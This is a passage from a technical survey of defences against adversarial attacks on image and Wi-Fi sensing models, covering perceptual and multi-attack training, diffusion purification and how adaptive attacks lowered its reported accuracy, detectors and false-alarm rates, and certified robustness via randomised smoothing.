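Suppose a pixel attack on an image produces a loss of 0.4 and a rotation produces a loss of 1.6. Training on the average loss, 1.0, uses both perturbed images in the update and is meant to improve average accuracy. Training on the maximum loss, 1.6, uses only the rotated version of that image and is meant to improve union accuracy.

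The average and maximum objectives both worked fairly well on CIFAR-10. Against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together with small rotations and shifts, union accuracy was 65.2% with the average objective and 65.7% with the maximum objective, compared with 8.7% for a model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ and 0.0% for one trained only on rotations and shifts. But models trained against several attacks usually scored 5 to 10 points lower than models trained for each attack alone, and Tramèr and Boneh prove for a simple task that defenses against some attack types conflict.

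They also found two problems that training on more attack types does not solve. One is that an attacker can combine attacks, using part of the permitted rotation and part of the permitted pixel change. This reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though the model had trained on both kinds of attack.

The other problem appeared on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A model trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to about 52% when the testers added attacks that do not use gradients. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and the model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient-based attack has no signal to follow towards those larger changes. Training had therefore made the perturbations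 harder to find without making them harmless. A developer who tests only with the attacks used in training could easily miss this.

### Training against changes people would not notice

Instead of listing attack types, Laidlaw and colleagues trained against one much larger set, meant to contain every change too small for a person to see. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a learned measure of visible difference. To compare two images, LPIPS passes both through a neural network, rescales the activations in each layer and joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

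$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human judgement. They showed online participants two images for a second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether the images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of participants who answered "different" had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance.

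Perceptual adversarial training uses the objective above with $S(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \epsilon\}$. The inner search is harder because a network now defines the boundary of the set, so the training attack maximises the loss minus a penalty that grows once the distance exceeds $\epsilon$.

The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | StAdv | Union of four attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
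|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum over the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, StAdv and ReColor), yet it had a higher union accuracy than the model trained on all four and took a quarter of the training time. It also did better on StAdv than a model trained only on StAdv (53.9%). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its union accuracy over five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that attacks people find about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel norms, so a pixel-norm set large enough to contain them all would be too large to train on.

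This is good evidence that training on one well-chosen set of perturbations can protect against several attack types. It is weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond the set, because the perceptual set already contains most of the perturbations the test attacks can produce. It leaves out some attacks that people can see, such as patches. The last column also shows that the model resists only a small part of its own training set, since the strongest perceptual attack leaves 9.8% accuracy. The results also depend on the choice of measure. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduced a version of LPIPS that is harder to fool, and found perceptually trained models highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by it.

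It is unclear how to apply the idea to other sensors. No one looks at raw Wi-Fi channel data, so a learned distance cannot be based on human judgement. A heat attack on a thermal camera can change the image greatly, so a set limited to small perturbations would exclude it.

### Limiting how far the features can move

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a known set $S$ should carry over to a larger, unknown set $T$ that contains it. They split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier on top, and defined the variation of the features over a perturbation set $N$ as

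$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,\,w\,\in\,N(x)} \|h(u) - h(w)\|_2\Big].$$

This is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. If the features are the logits and two versions of the pedestrian image give (2, 1) and (1, 2), the distance between them is 1.41.

Variation limits how much worse the unknown set can be. For an image $x$, let $x_T$ be the version in $T$ with the highest loss. The image $x$ itself belongs to $S$, so the highest loss in $S$ is at least the loss on $x$. The extra loss from facing $T$ is therefore at most the difference in loss between $x_T$ and $x$. If moving the features by one unit can change the loss by at most $C$, averaging over images gives

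$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; C \cdot V(h, T).$$

The defender can't compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. The argument therefore needs an "expansion function" $s$, for which $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ holds for every feature extractor that the model could learn, with $s(v)$ shrinking to zero as $v$ does. If one exists, reducing variation over the known set also tightens the limit for the unknown set. Variation regularisation does this by adding a penalty to the loss for each image:

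$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{u,\,w\,\in\,S(x)} \|h(u) - h(w)\|_2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

For a CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under the union of $\ell_2$ and StAdv attacks from 0.8% to 34.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With $\ell_\infty$ training, the penalty raised accuracy under the union of all tested attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell by about ten points.

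Combining the penalty with perceptual training looks more useful. A perceptual model with a small $\epsilon$ had 86.6% clean accuracy but only 2.1% union accuracy. Adding the penalty raised union accuracy to 24.9% and reduced clean accuracy only to 85.1%. This nearly matches the union accuracy of the perceptual model in the table, with clean accuracy 13.5 points higher.

The weak point is the expansion function. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists between $\ell_p$ sets when the feature extractor is linear. For neural networks, they report only measurements from 315 saved versions of a network, for pairs of $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ sets. They say that the bound can be quite loose and that the method's success depends on an expansion function existing. A camera model's features might barely change under any small pixel change, yet change greatly when pulsed light darkens one exposure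 of an HDR image. Reducing variation over pixel changes would then not guarantee robustness to the light.

### Rehearsing for an unknown attack

Meta Invariance Defense builds the problem of unknown attacks into training. Zhang and colleagues first train a teacher on clean images. The teacher has an encoder that turns an image into features, a classifier that labels the features, and a decoder that turns them back into an image. They then freeze the teacher and train a student encoder to produce the same features from perturbed images.

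The training attacks come from a pool of four: PGD and MIM (a version of PGD with momentum), each in an untargeted form that accepts any wrong label and a targeted form that aims for a particular one. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick three attacks to serve as the known ones, and use them to perturb the training images. Call these images $x'$.
2. Compute a loss $J$ with three parts. The student's features for a perturbed image should match the teacher's features for the clean one. If the decoder turns the student's features back into an image, the teacher should find the same features in it. And the teacher's classifier should give the right label.
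3. Take one trial step on this loss, which gives a temporary student with weights $\theta - \alpha \nabla J(x', \theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Test the temporary student on images $x''$ perturbed with the fourth attack, the simulated unknown. Add this loss to the first one, and use the total to update the original student.

The trial step changes what training rewards. To a first approximation,

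$$J\big(x'', \theta - \alpha \nabla J(x', \theta)\big) \approx J(x'', \theta) - \alpha\, \nabla J(x'', \theta) \cdot \nabla J(x', \theta).$$

The last term lowers the total when the two gradients point the same way, meaning that a change to the weights that helps against the three known attacks also helps against the fourth. Training therefore favours weights at which the two gradients align.

Zhang and colleagues tested the student on five methods outside the pool: FGSM, BIM, CW, AutoAttack and JSMA. Three had both targeted and untargeted versions, making eight attacks. On CIFAR-10, mean accuracy over the eight was 57.0%, compared with 53.4% for ordinary adversarial training and 56.5% for ARN, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison. On the full ImageNet, without JSMA, mean accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 55.3% for adversarial training. The rehearsal itself seems to help a little.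 Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 50.2% with training on the pool alone to 52.4%, and the teacher's guidance raised accuracy further to 53.3%.

These numbers are weaker evidence about unknown attacks than they seem. FGSM, BIM and the most commonly used version of AutoAttack search the same kind of $\ell_\infty$ set as PGD, so they are not new attack types. CW and JSMA differ more from PGD. Zhang and colleagues also tested StAdv, on which accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 47.5% for adversarial training.

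The tests were also easier than a real attack on the student. CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher under untargeted PGD (69.9%) than on clean images (64.5%) because Zhang and colleagues generated the test perturbations on the frozen teacher, so they measured transfer from one model to another. An adaptive attacker would target the student, and accuracy would probably be much lower.

The most informative experiment removed the targeted attacks from the pool. Accuracy under targeted BIM, which was never in the pool, fell from 59.4% to 31.7%. Targeted and untargeted attacks can produce exactly the same images and differ only in which wrong answer they are designed to cause. Since leaving out that one variation nearly halved accuracy, the features were not very independent of the attacks that produced them.

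### A Wi-Fi example

RobustSense, also called SecureSense, applies the same idea to Wi-Fi channel data. Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *RobustSense*, set up two ordinary routers in a laboratory and recorded six activities, including walking, boxing and falling down. They trained a network on three versions of each recording: the original, one with random Gaussian noise, and one perturbed by FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Besides the usual loss on the original, the network pays a penalty when its three predictions disagree:

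$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} D_{KL}\big(p_k \,\|\, \bar p\big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the set of class probabilities for version $k$, $\bar p$ is the average of the three sets, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "falling" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on the three versions, the average is 0.7 and the penalty pulls all three towards it. Yang and colleagues found that training the network with this penalty was more stable than training it to predict the right label on each version separately.

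Their unseen attack applied FGSM and then added noise. With the defence, mean accuracy over a range of attack strengths was 92.3%, compared with 37.0% for an undefended network and 80.4% for the best form of adversarial training they tried. Accuracy on unperturbed recordings rose from 96.6% to 98.1%. On a second data set, where the network identified 12 people by their gait, accuracy under a full-strength attack on a single antenna was 82.4% with the defence and 49.5% without it.

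The test was fairly easy, though. The network had trained on both components of the unseen attack, and when Yang and colleagues randomised the attack strengths, they used the same ranges for training and testing. They didn't try an iterative attack such as PGD, or one designed with the consistency penalty in mind. They also edited the recorded data directly, as Han and colleagues say most earlier attacks on activity recognition did. An attacker who transmits a signal instead has less control over what the system receives, but doesn't need to break into it.

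*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, November 2025), a broader Wi-Fi study, compared five model designs on four public data sets. It tested them against white-box attacks, transfer attacks and universal attacks, which apply a single perturbation to every input. The attacks were run without limits and within limits based on radio physics, and the defences tested included adversarial training. Simple designs consistently withstood attacks better than large sequence and vision models. A Wi-Fi developer might therefore gain as much from choosing a smaller model as from using a more elaborate training method.

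### What the training costs

Meta Invariance Defense took 2,530 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, about four times as long as adversarial training and 140 times as long as ordinary training. This computation happens before deployment rather than in the car, but the developer must repeat it whenever the model needs retraining. With the average and maximum objectives, training time grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

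The loss of clean accuracy is more serious for a system that people use every day. On CIFAR-10, a model given perceptual training misclassified 23 more clean images in every hundred than one trained in the ordinary way. In a car, where most frames are clean, a loss that large would probably do more harm than the attacks the training prevented. The loss can be smaller, however. On ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues started from a large pre-trained model, clean accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.6%. More training data may also help. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that robust accuracy dropped when the attacks covered three norms, but that larger training sets reduced both clean and robust error.

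The results also depend heavily on which training attacks the developer chooses. In 2025, Dai and colleagues trained models on one attack each and tested them on twelve. A model trained on StAdv had an average accuracy of 45.3% but a union accuracy of 1.0%, and one trained on simulated snow had 29.5% and 0.05%. A regularisation penalty raised the averages by a few points but left both union accuracies below 2%, in line with the very low worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench. Training on a larger pool of attacks helps somewhat but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. When Zhang and colleagues added FGSM and BIM to their pool, CIFAR-10 accuracy under DDN, an attack outside the pool, rose from 54.7% to 58.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.5% to 58.4%.

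Recent work in vision still uses rehearsal, but often to prepare for something other than a new attack. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) concerns models that match images of the same person across cameras. Its trial steps are much like those of Meta Invariance Defense, but it holds out people's identities, so the trials prepare the model for new people. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one model to ease the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It beat the adversarial training baselines on kinds of image damage absent from training, such as glass blur, but no attacker chose that damage to cause errors.

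*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), which studies models that identify how a radio signal encodes its data, supports only part of the original claim. It argues that adversarial training generalises poorly because it can only use a finite set of attacks. Its method still trains the model on many simulated attacks before deployment, but the aim is a model that can adjust quickly. When a new attack appears, the defender collects a few examples and adapts the model to them.

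## The view that each input should be cleaned or checked on arrival

Every training method in the previous section starts from a set of simulated attacks and protects less well against attacks outside that set. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and process each input as it arrives. They either purify the input, using a filter that tries to remove any perturbation before it reaches the model, or run a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Both approaches need a description of normal data, and defenders have plenty of normal data before anyone invents the attack.

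Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue for filters in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Their filter, DiffPure, is trained only on clean images. It requires no assumptions about the form of the attack or the classifier it protects, so a carmaker could in principle add it to cars already on the road without retraining their perception models. On attacks not used to train the defences, the researchers reported accuracy with DiffPure up to 36 percentage points higher than with the latest adversarial training methods.

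### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that learns to remove noise. During training, the developer adds known amounts of random noise to clean images, and a network learns to predict the noise. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, the trained network can produce a new image. DiffPure enters this process partway through:

1. The defender chooses a noise level. For CIFAR-10, the usual choice is step 100 of the model's 1,000.
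2. The filter mixes the incoming image $x'$ with fresh random noise $z$. At step 100 of a common noise schedule, the mixture is about $0.947\,x' + 0.321\,z$.
3. The network predicts the noise. The filter removes a small part of it, adds a little new noise, and repeats until it reaches step 0.
4. The classifier labels the result.

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where the standard $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise in step 2 is therefore typically about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

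Suppose a clean value is 0.50, the attacker raises it to 0.56, and the random draw is 1.2. The mixture is 0.947 × 0.56 + 0.321 × 1.2 = 0.915. If the network predicted the noise perfectly and the filter removed it in one step, the result would be 0.56, with the perturbation intact. To get back to 0.50, the network has to predict 1.38, counting the perturbation as part of the noise. DiffPure relies on this kind of error, which is plausible because the network was trained only on clean images and estimates what lies under the noise from what such images usually look like.

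### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise brings the distributions of perturbed and clean images closer together. Too little noise leaves them distinguishable, with much of the perturbation intact, but too much erases the picture, and the diffusion model fills the gap with something plausible. For example, a speed-limit sign might come back looking realistic but showing a different number.

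A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can be from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|d\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_1 + \gamma\, C_2,$$

where $d$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with the noise level, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on it. The last two terms are the price of adding noise. The limit is never smaller than $\|d\|$, so the theorem explains why a defender should avoid too much noise, but it doesn't show that purification removes the perturbation.

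Experiments broadly support the trade-off. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the level from 30 to 300 steps on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell as the level rose, while accuracy under attack rose up to about 200 steps and then fell. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) also found that a moderate level was the most robust.

Later designs try to soften the trade-off:

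- Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, retrain the diffusion model to go from noisy perturbed images back to clean ones, so that it learns to count the perturbation as noise. This gained 4.4 points on average over DiffPure on CIFAR-10, but the training needs simulated attacks again.
- *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each image.
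- Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine several levels. Estimates made at high noise supply the overall structure, and estimates made at low noise restore the detail.

These methods all work best when the perturbation is small compared with the content of the image. Nie and colleagues describe perturbations as small local structures that noise washes out first. Neither a sticker on a road sign nor the darkening that pulsed light causes in an HDR camera is small in this sense. A phantom obstacle produced by a mirror may look like normal LiDAR data, in which case a filter that models normal data has no basis for removing it. These methods may therefore fail against some attacks even though they don't need a list of attacks in advance.

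### How the accuracy figure fell

DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images looked excellent in 2022, but it has fallen with almost every improvement in testing. The latest figure comes from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; revised February 2026). The first four rows below come from a comparison by Li and colleagues, and all five rows use $\ell_\infty$ attacks or similar small, bounded changes.

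| Test | What the attacker does | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple approximation | Treats the filter as if it changed nothing | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Estimates gradients through the filter | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Uses better gradients, averaged over random draws | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Uses gradients through every step, with a longer search | 45.83% |
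| Kassis and colleagues, latest | Uses corrected gradients and gets several tries per image | below 17.19% |

The defence hardly changed between these tests. An adaptive attacker wants the gradient through the filter and the classifier together. But the filter runs a large network about a hundred times, and storing all the intermediate results takes a huge amount of memory. The filter also draws new noise each time it runs, so the gradient keeps changing. Each test dealt with these obstacles better than the one before.

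The simple approximation, BPDA, skips the filter when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image. Diffusion filters change even clean images substantially, so the approximation gives the attacker misleading gradients.

Nie and colleagues computed gradients by solving a second equation, which saves memory. Lee and Kim found that numerical errors made these gradients unreliable. They instead passed gradients directly through a shortened version of the filter and averaged them over 20 random purifications at each step of the attack. With a smaller classifier than the one in the table, accuracy fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. They also found AutoAttack, the standard test suite for adversarially trained models, unsuitable here because it left accuracy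 at 63.60%.

Li and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps, computing gradients through every step of the filter. Doubling the number of attack steps or random purifications made almost no difference. This suggested that the true figure was about 46%, but it showed only that more of the same attack would not help.

The last fall has two causes. Kassis and colleagues found errors in how earlier tests had computed gradients, and also changed what counts as a success for the attacker. Earlier tests purified the final perturbed image once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had pointed out that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has an independent 10% chance of failing, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

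The right count depends on the system. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition login needs only one success, but a car's tracker usually ignores an object that appears in a single frame, so the attacker has to succeed in a good share of frames. For the car, it makes more sense to purify several copies and take the majority label. Kassis and colleagues found that this helped only partly. When they used perturbations that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, accuracy fell to about zero even with the majority vote. This result weakens the view that a filter needs no list of attacks, because DiffPure had held up better against changes to individual pixels than against these smooth perturbations.

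### Randomness and real cleaning

Whatever protection remains does not seem to come from restoring the clean image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purifying perturbed CIFAR-10 images moved them further from the clean ones, increasing the average $\ell_2$ distance from 1.08 to 3.64. A standard measure of visible similarity also got worse.

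To find out what was protecting the classifier, they fixed the filter's random draws and let the attacker use the same ones. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, had run a similar test and also concluded that randomness accounts for most of the robustness. An attacker who doesn't know the draws can average over many possible ones, but this does not fully solve the problem, because the average of many good attack directions can be a poor direction for any one draw.

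The remaining 23.7% reflects a real effect. With the draws fixed, the filter moves similar images to nearly the same place. Liu and Wei found that a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 around an image shrank to 0.24, so a perturbation reaches the classifier at about a quarter of its original size. More noise shrinks the neighbourhood further, and accuracy with fixed draws rose from 0.1% at step 10 to 8.6% at step 50 and 35.3% at step 150.

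Liu and colleagues say that giving the attacker the random draws is realistic if the attacker knows the seed of the random number generator. A careful defender can keep the seed secret, and then 23.7% understates the protection. But this protection from randomness lasts only until someone finds perturbations that work for most draws, which Kassis and colleagues seem to have done.

A filter without randomness would avoid the argument. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes one that reached 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full knowledge of it, compared with 39.16% for the previous best. But the attack was a 20-step version of BPDA, which approximates gradients. Similar approximations put DiffPure's accuracy at 81.40%, and better gradients lowered it to 45.83%, so PurSAMERE's figure may well fall too. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that purifiers which run an optimisation on each input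 can look far more robust than they are if the attack does not properly compute gradients through that optimisation.

### Whether the filter beats leaving the model alone

A defender also needs to know what a filter adds to a model that is already fairly robust. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, studied defences that adjust the input or the model while the system runs. They found no significant gain over static models, which stay fixed after training.

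Lee and Kim's experiments point the same way for diffusion filters. They put a filter in front of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Classifier | No filter | Filter at step 100 | Filter at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| A stronger model | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The filter made both classifiers less accurate under attack, and the better one lost more accuracy. A likely reason is that the classifiers had trained on perturbed images but not on purified ones. Another run-time defence, SODEF, lowered accuracy from 53.69% to 49.28%.

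Filters compare better with adversarial training in other settings, though the evidence predates the strongest tests. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's improved filter reached 42.15% accuracy under attack, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained model in their comparison. Li and colleagues found that their filter did much better than adversarial training on attacks that neither defense had been prepared for.

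Purification also takes time. A camera at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and DiffPure runs its network about a hundred times on each image. Li and colleagues found that a version without randomness in the denoising could purify an image in a single step, with 91.80% clean accuracy and 41.41% accuracy under attack. Speed may therefore be a smaller obstacle than robustness.

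### NoiFi, a detector for Wi-Fi sensing

A detector has an easier task than a filter because it only has to flag that something is wrong. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presented NoiFi, which checks Wi-Fi channel state information and needs no examples of attacks.

The idea follows from how small perturbations work. In the first section's example, a million tiny changes closed a gap of 1 between the logits because they all pushed in the same direction. If someone shuffles those changes among the million positions, about half will push the opposite way, and the total effect typically shrinks to about 0.001, even though the changes are as large as before. Shuffling ordinary noise makes little difference because its changes weren't aligned to begin with.

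NoiFi applies this test to each reading:

1. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean readings from noisy ones, produces a clean version of the reading. NoiFi subtracts this from the original to estimate the noise.
2. It shuffles the values of the estimated noise at random to make five variants.
3. It passes the estimated noise and the variants through the sensing model, stopping before the last layer. Each one yields 512 features.
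4. It computes the average distance between the features of the estimated noise, $\tau$, and those of the variants, $\tau_i$:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \|\tau - \tau_i\|_2.$$

5. If $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold set on clean readings, it raises an alarm.

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on UT-HAR, which covers seven human activities, and RoboFiSense, which covers eight movements of a robot arm. They attacked both with FGSM, BIM, PGD and a universal perturbation. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. NoiFi scored between 0.936 and 1.000 on UT-HAR and between 0.993 and 1.000 on RoboFiSense, including when the attacker built the perturbation on a different model. Each check took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer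 with a graphics card.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a real system needs. With its threshold set for about 1% false alarms, NoiFi caught only 45% of the FGSM attacks on UT-HAR, despite AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.936. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to FGSM being a weak attack that sometimes fails to produce an adversarial pattern. But FGSM succeeded in 72% of white-box attempts on that data set, so the missed attacks probably included some that worked. NoiSec, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers, caught every FGSM attack built on a different model.

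The choice of benign readings also made the main test easier. Shahriar and colleagues created them by adding shuffled attack noise to clean readings, and NoiFi treats shuffled noise as normal. They tried more realistic noise with only one attack, BIM. NoiFi's AUROC was 0.986 with scattered errors and 0.979 with short bursts of interference, while NoiSec's fell to 0.936 and 0.904. The researchers did not test a move to a new room, where the autoencoder might reconstruct clean readings badly and leave patterns in the estimated noise that are unrelated to an attack.

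The test against an adaptive attacker is more impressive. This attacker knew how the score worked and searched for perturbations that would fool the sensing model while keeping $\alpha$ low. On UT-HAR, the more weight the attacker gave to avoiding detection, the less often the attack succeeded, and AUROC stayed close to 1. This makes sense because the alignment that raises the score also makes the perturbation effective.

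The test did not include attempts to fool the autoencoder, because the attacker computed the score from the perturbation itself. If the autoencoder reconstructed a perturbation as part of the signal, little noise would be left to examine. Shahriar and colleagues also excluded attacks that work without gradients, because these take too long to run on live readings (one took 37 seconds). But an attacker could still prepare a universal perturbation in advance, when speed doesn't matter.

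The four attacks used to test NoiFi all add small, gradient-based changes to the data. By the definitions used earlier, they are close to one attack type, so they are limited evidence of how far NoiFi generalises. An attacker who replayed a recording of a real gesture would not need any aligned noise, and NoiFi would probably miss the replay. Other detectors have a mixed record even on these four attacks. On UT-HAR, MagNet had an AUROC of 0.980 against white-box FGSM but 0.578 against the universal perturbation. Detectors for industrial sensors have also failed when both the model and the attack were unknown. NoiFi avoids the unknown-model problem by assuming that the defender has full access to the sensing model. It also assumes that the defender has trusted clean readings from every class.

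### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector runs on every input, and almost every input is clean. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent by the standards of most papers, gives 108 false alarms an hour. A rate of 1%, close to the setting for NoiFi's detailed results, would give 1,080. A Wi-Fi system that makes one decision a second would give 36 an hour at that rate.

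Real attacks are rare, so any given alarm is probably false. Suppose an attacker targets a car for one second in every 1,000 hours of driving, and the detector catches 27 of the 30 attacked frames. Over the same period, it raises 108,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 4,000 is real, so a driver or a planner would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Small tests can't establish that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for a car. Shahriar and colleagues used 100 perturbations per attack, with a matching set of benign ones. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign readings could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent benign readings without a false alarm. One false alarm per 1,000 hours of video would require a rate of about one in 100 million.

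Waiting for several alarms in a row prevents far fewer false alarms than it would if errors in different frames were independent. Requiring three consecutive alarms would add a delay of a tenth of a second and, with independent errors, reduce false alarms from 108 an hour to about one in 9,000 hours. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, however, so low sun that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 108 alarms an hour come in about 11 runs, and about nine of those last for three frames or more.

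Waiting for three alarms in a row also helps an attacker who switches the disturbance on and off. An attack that skips every third frame might keep a phantom object in the tracker without ever triggering that many consecutive alarms. A car that shouldn't brake at every alarm needs other evidence before it acts, such as a reading from a second sensor.

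## The view that a defence needs a proof over a stated class of perturbations

Accuracy figures for filters, detectors and adversarially trained models come from attacks that researchers have tried. DiffPure's figure kept falling as researchers found better attacks, although the defence hardly changed. Supporters of certificates want a figure that can't fall this way. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can change the model's output on a given input. It covers every attack method that stays inside the set, including ones nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on union accuracy over all the attacks in the set.

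The main certificates can cover unknown attacks because they do not require the defender to predict what the attacker will do. They assume only a limit on where or how much the attacker acts. Randomised smoothing limits the total size of the perturbation, patch certificates limit it to a small region of the image, and secure state estimation, from control theory, limits the number of sensors the attacker controls. Within those limits, the attacker can do anything and can change the attack at any moment.

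### Adding noise and counting votes

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$. To classify an input $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

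$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image "pedestrian" and 10% "background". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits these percentages, which has a flat boundary between the two labels, 1.28 standard deviations from the image. If an attacker pushes the image straight towards that boundary, 61% of the noisy copies are still labelled "pedestrian" after a push of 0.5, and the share falls to 50% only at 0.64. Any other classifier that labels 90% of the copies "pedestrian" can withstand a push at least as large, so the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside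 the network.

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If the classifier gives all 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at this noise level. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9. More noise would increase the radius further, but the classifier would have to recognise noisier images. At 33 milliseconds per frame, a car's camera system has little time to classify even 1,000 copies.

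Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. This was an advance, since no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. But an ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally within that radius could change each by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. The standard $\ell_\infty$ attack allows eight levels. Gaussian noise also certifies only $\ell_2$ balls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certifies other shapes with other kinds of noise, and negative results about smoothing.

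A certificate also proves only that a label is stable, so a certified label can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that push an image far enough that the smoothed classifier gives it a wrong label and certifies that label.

### Smoothing on Wi-Fi data

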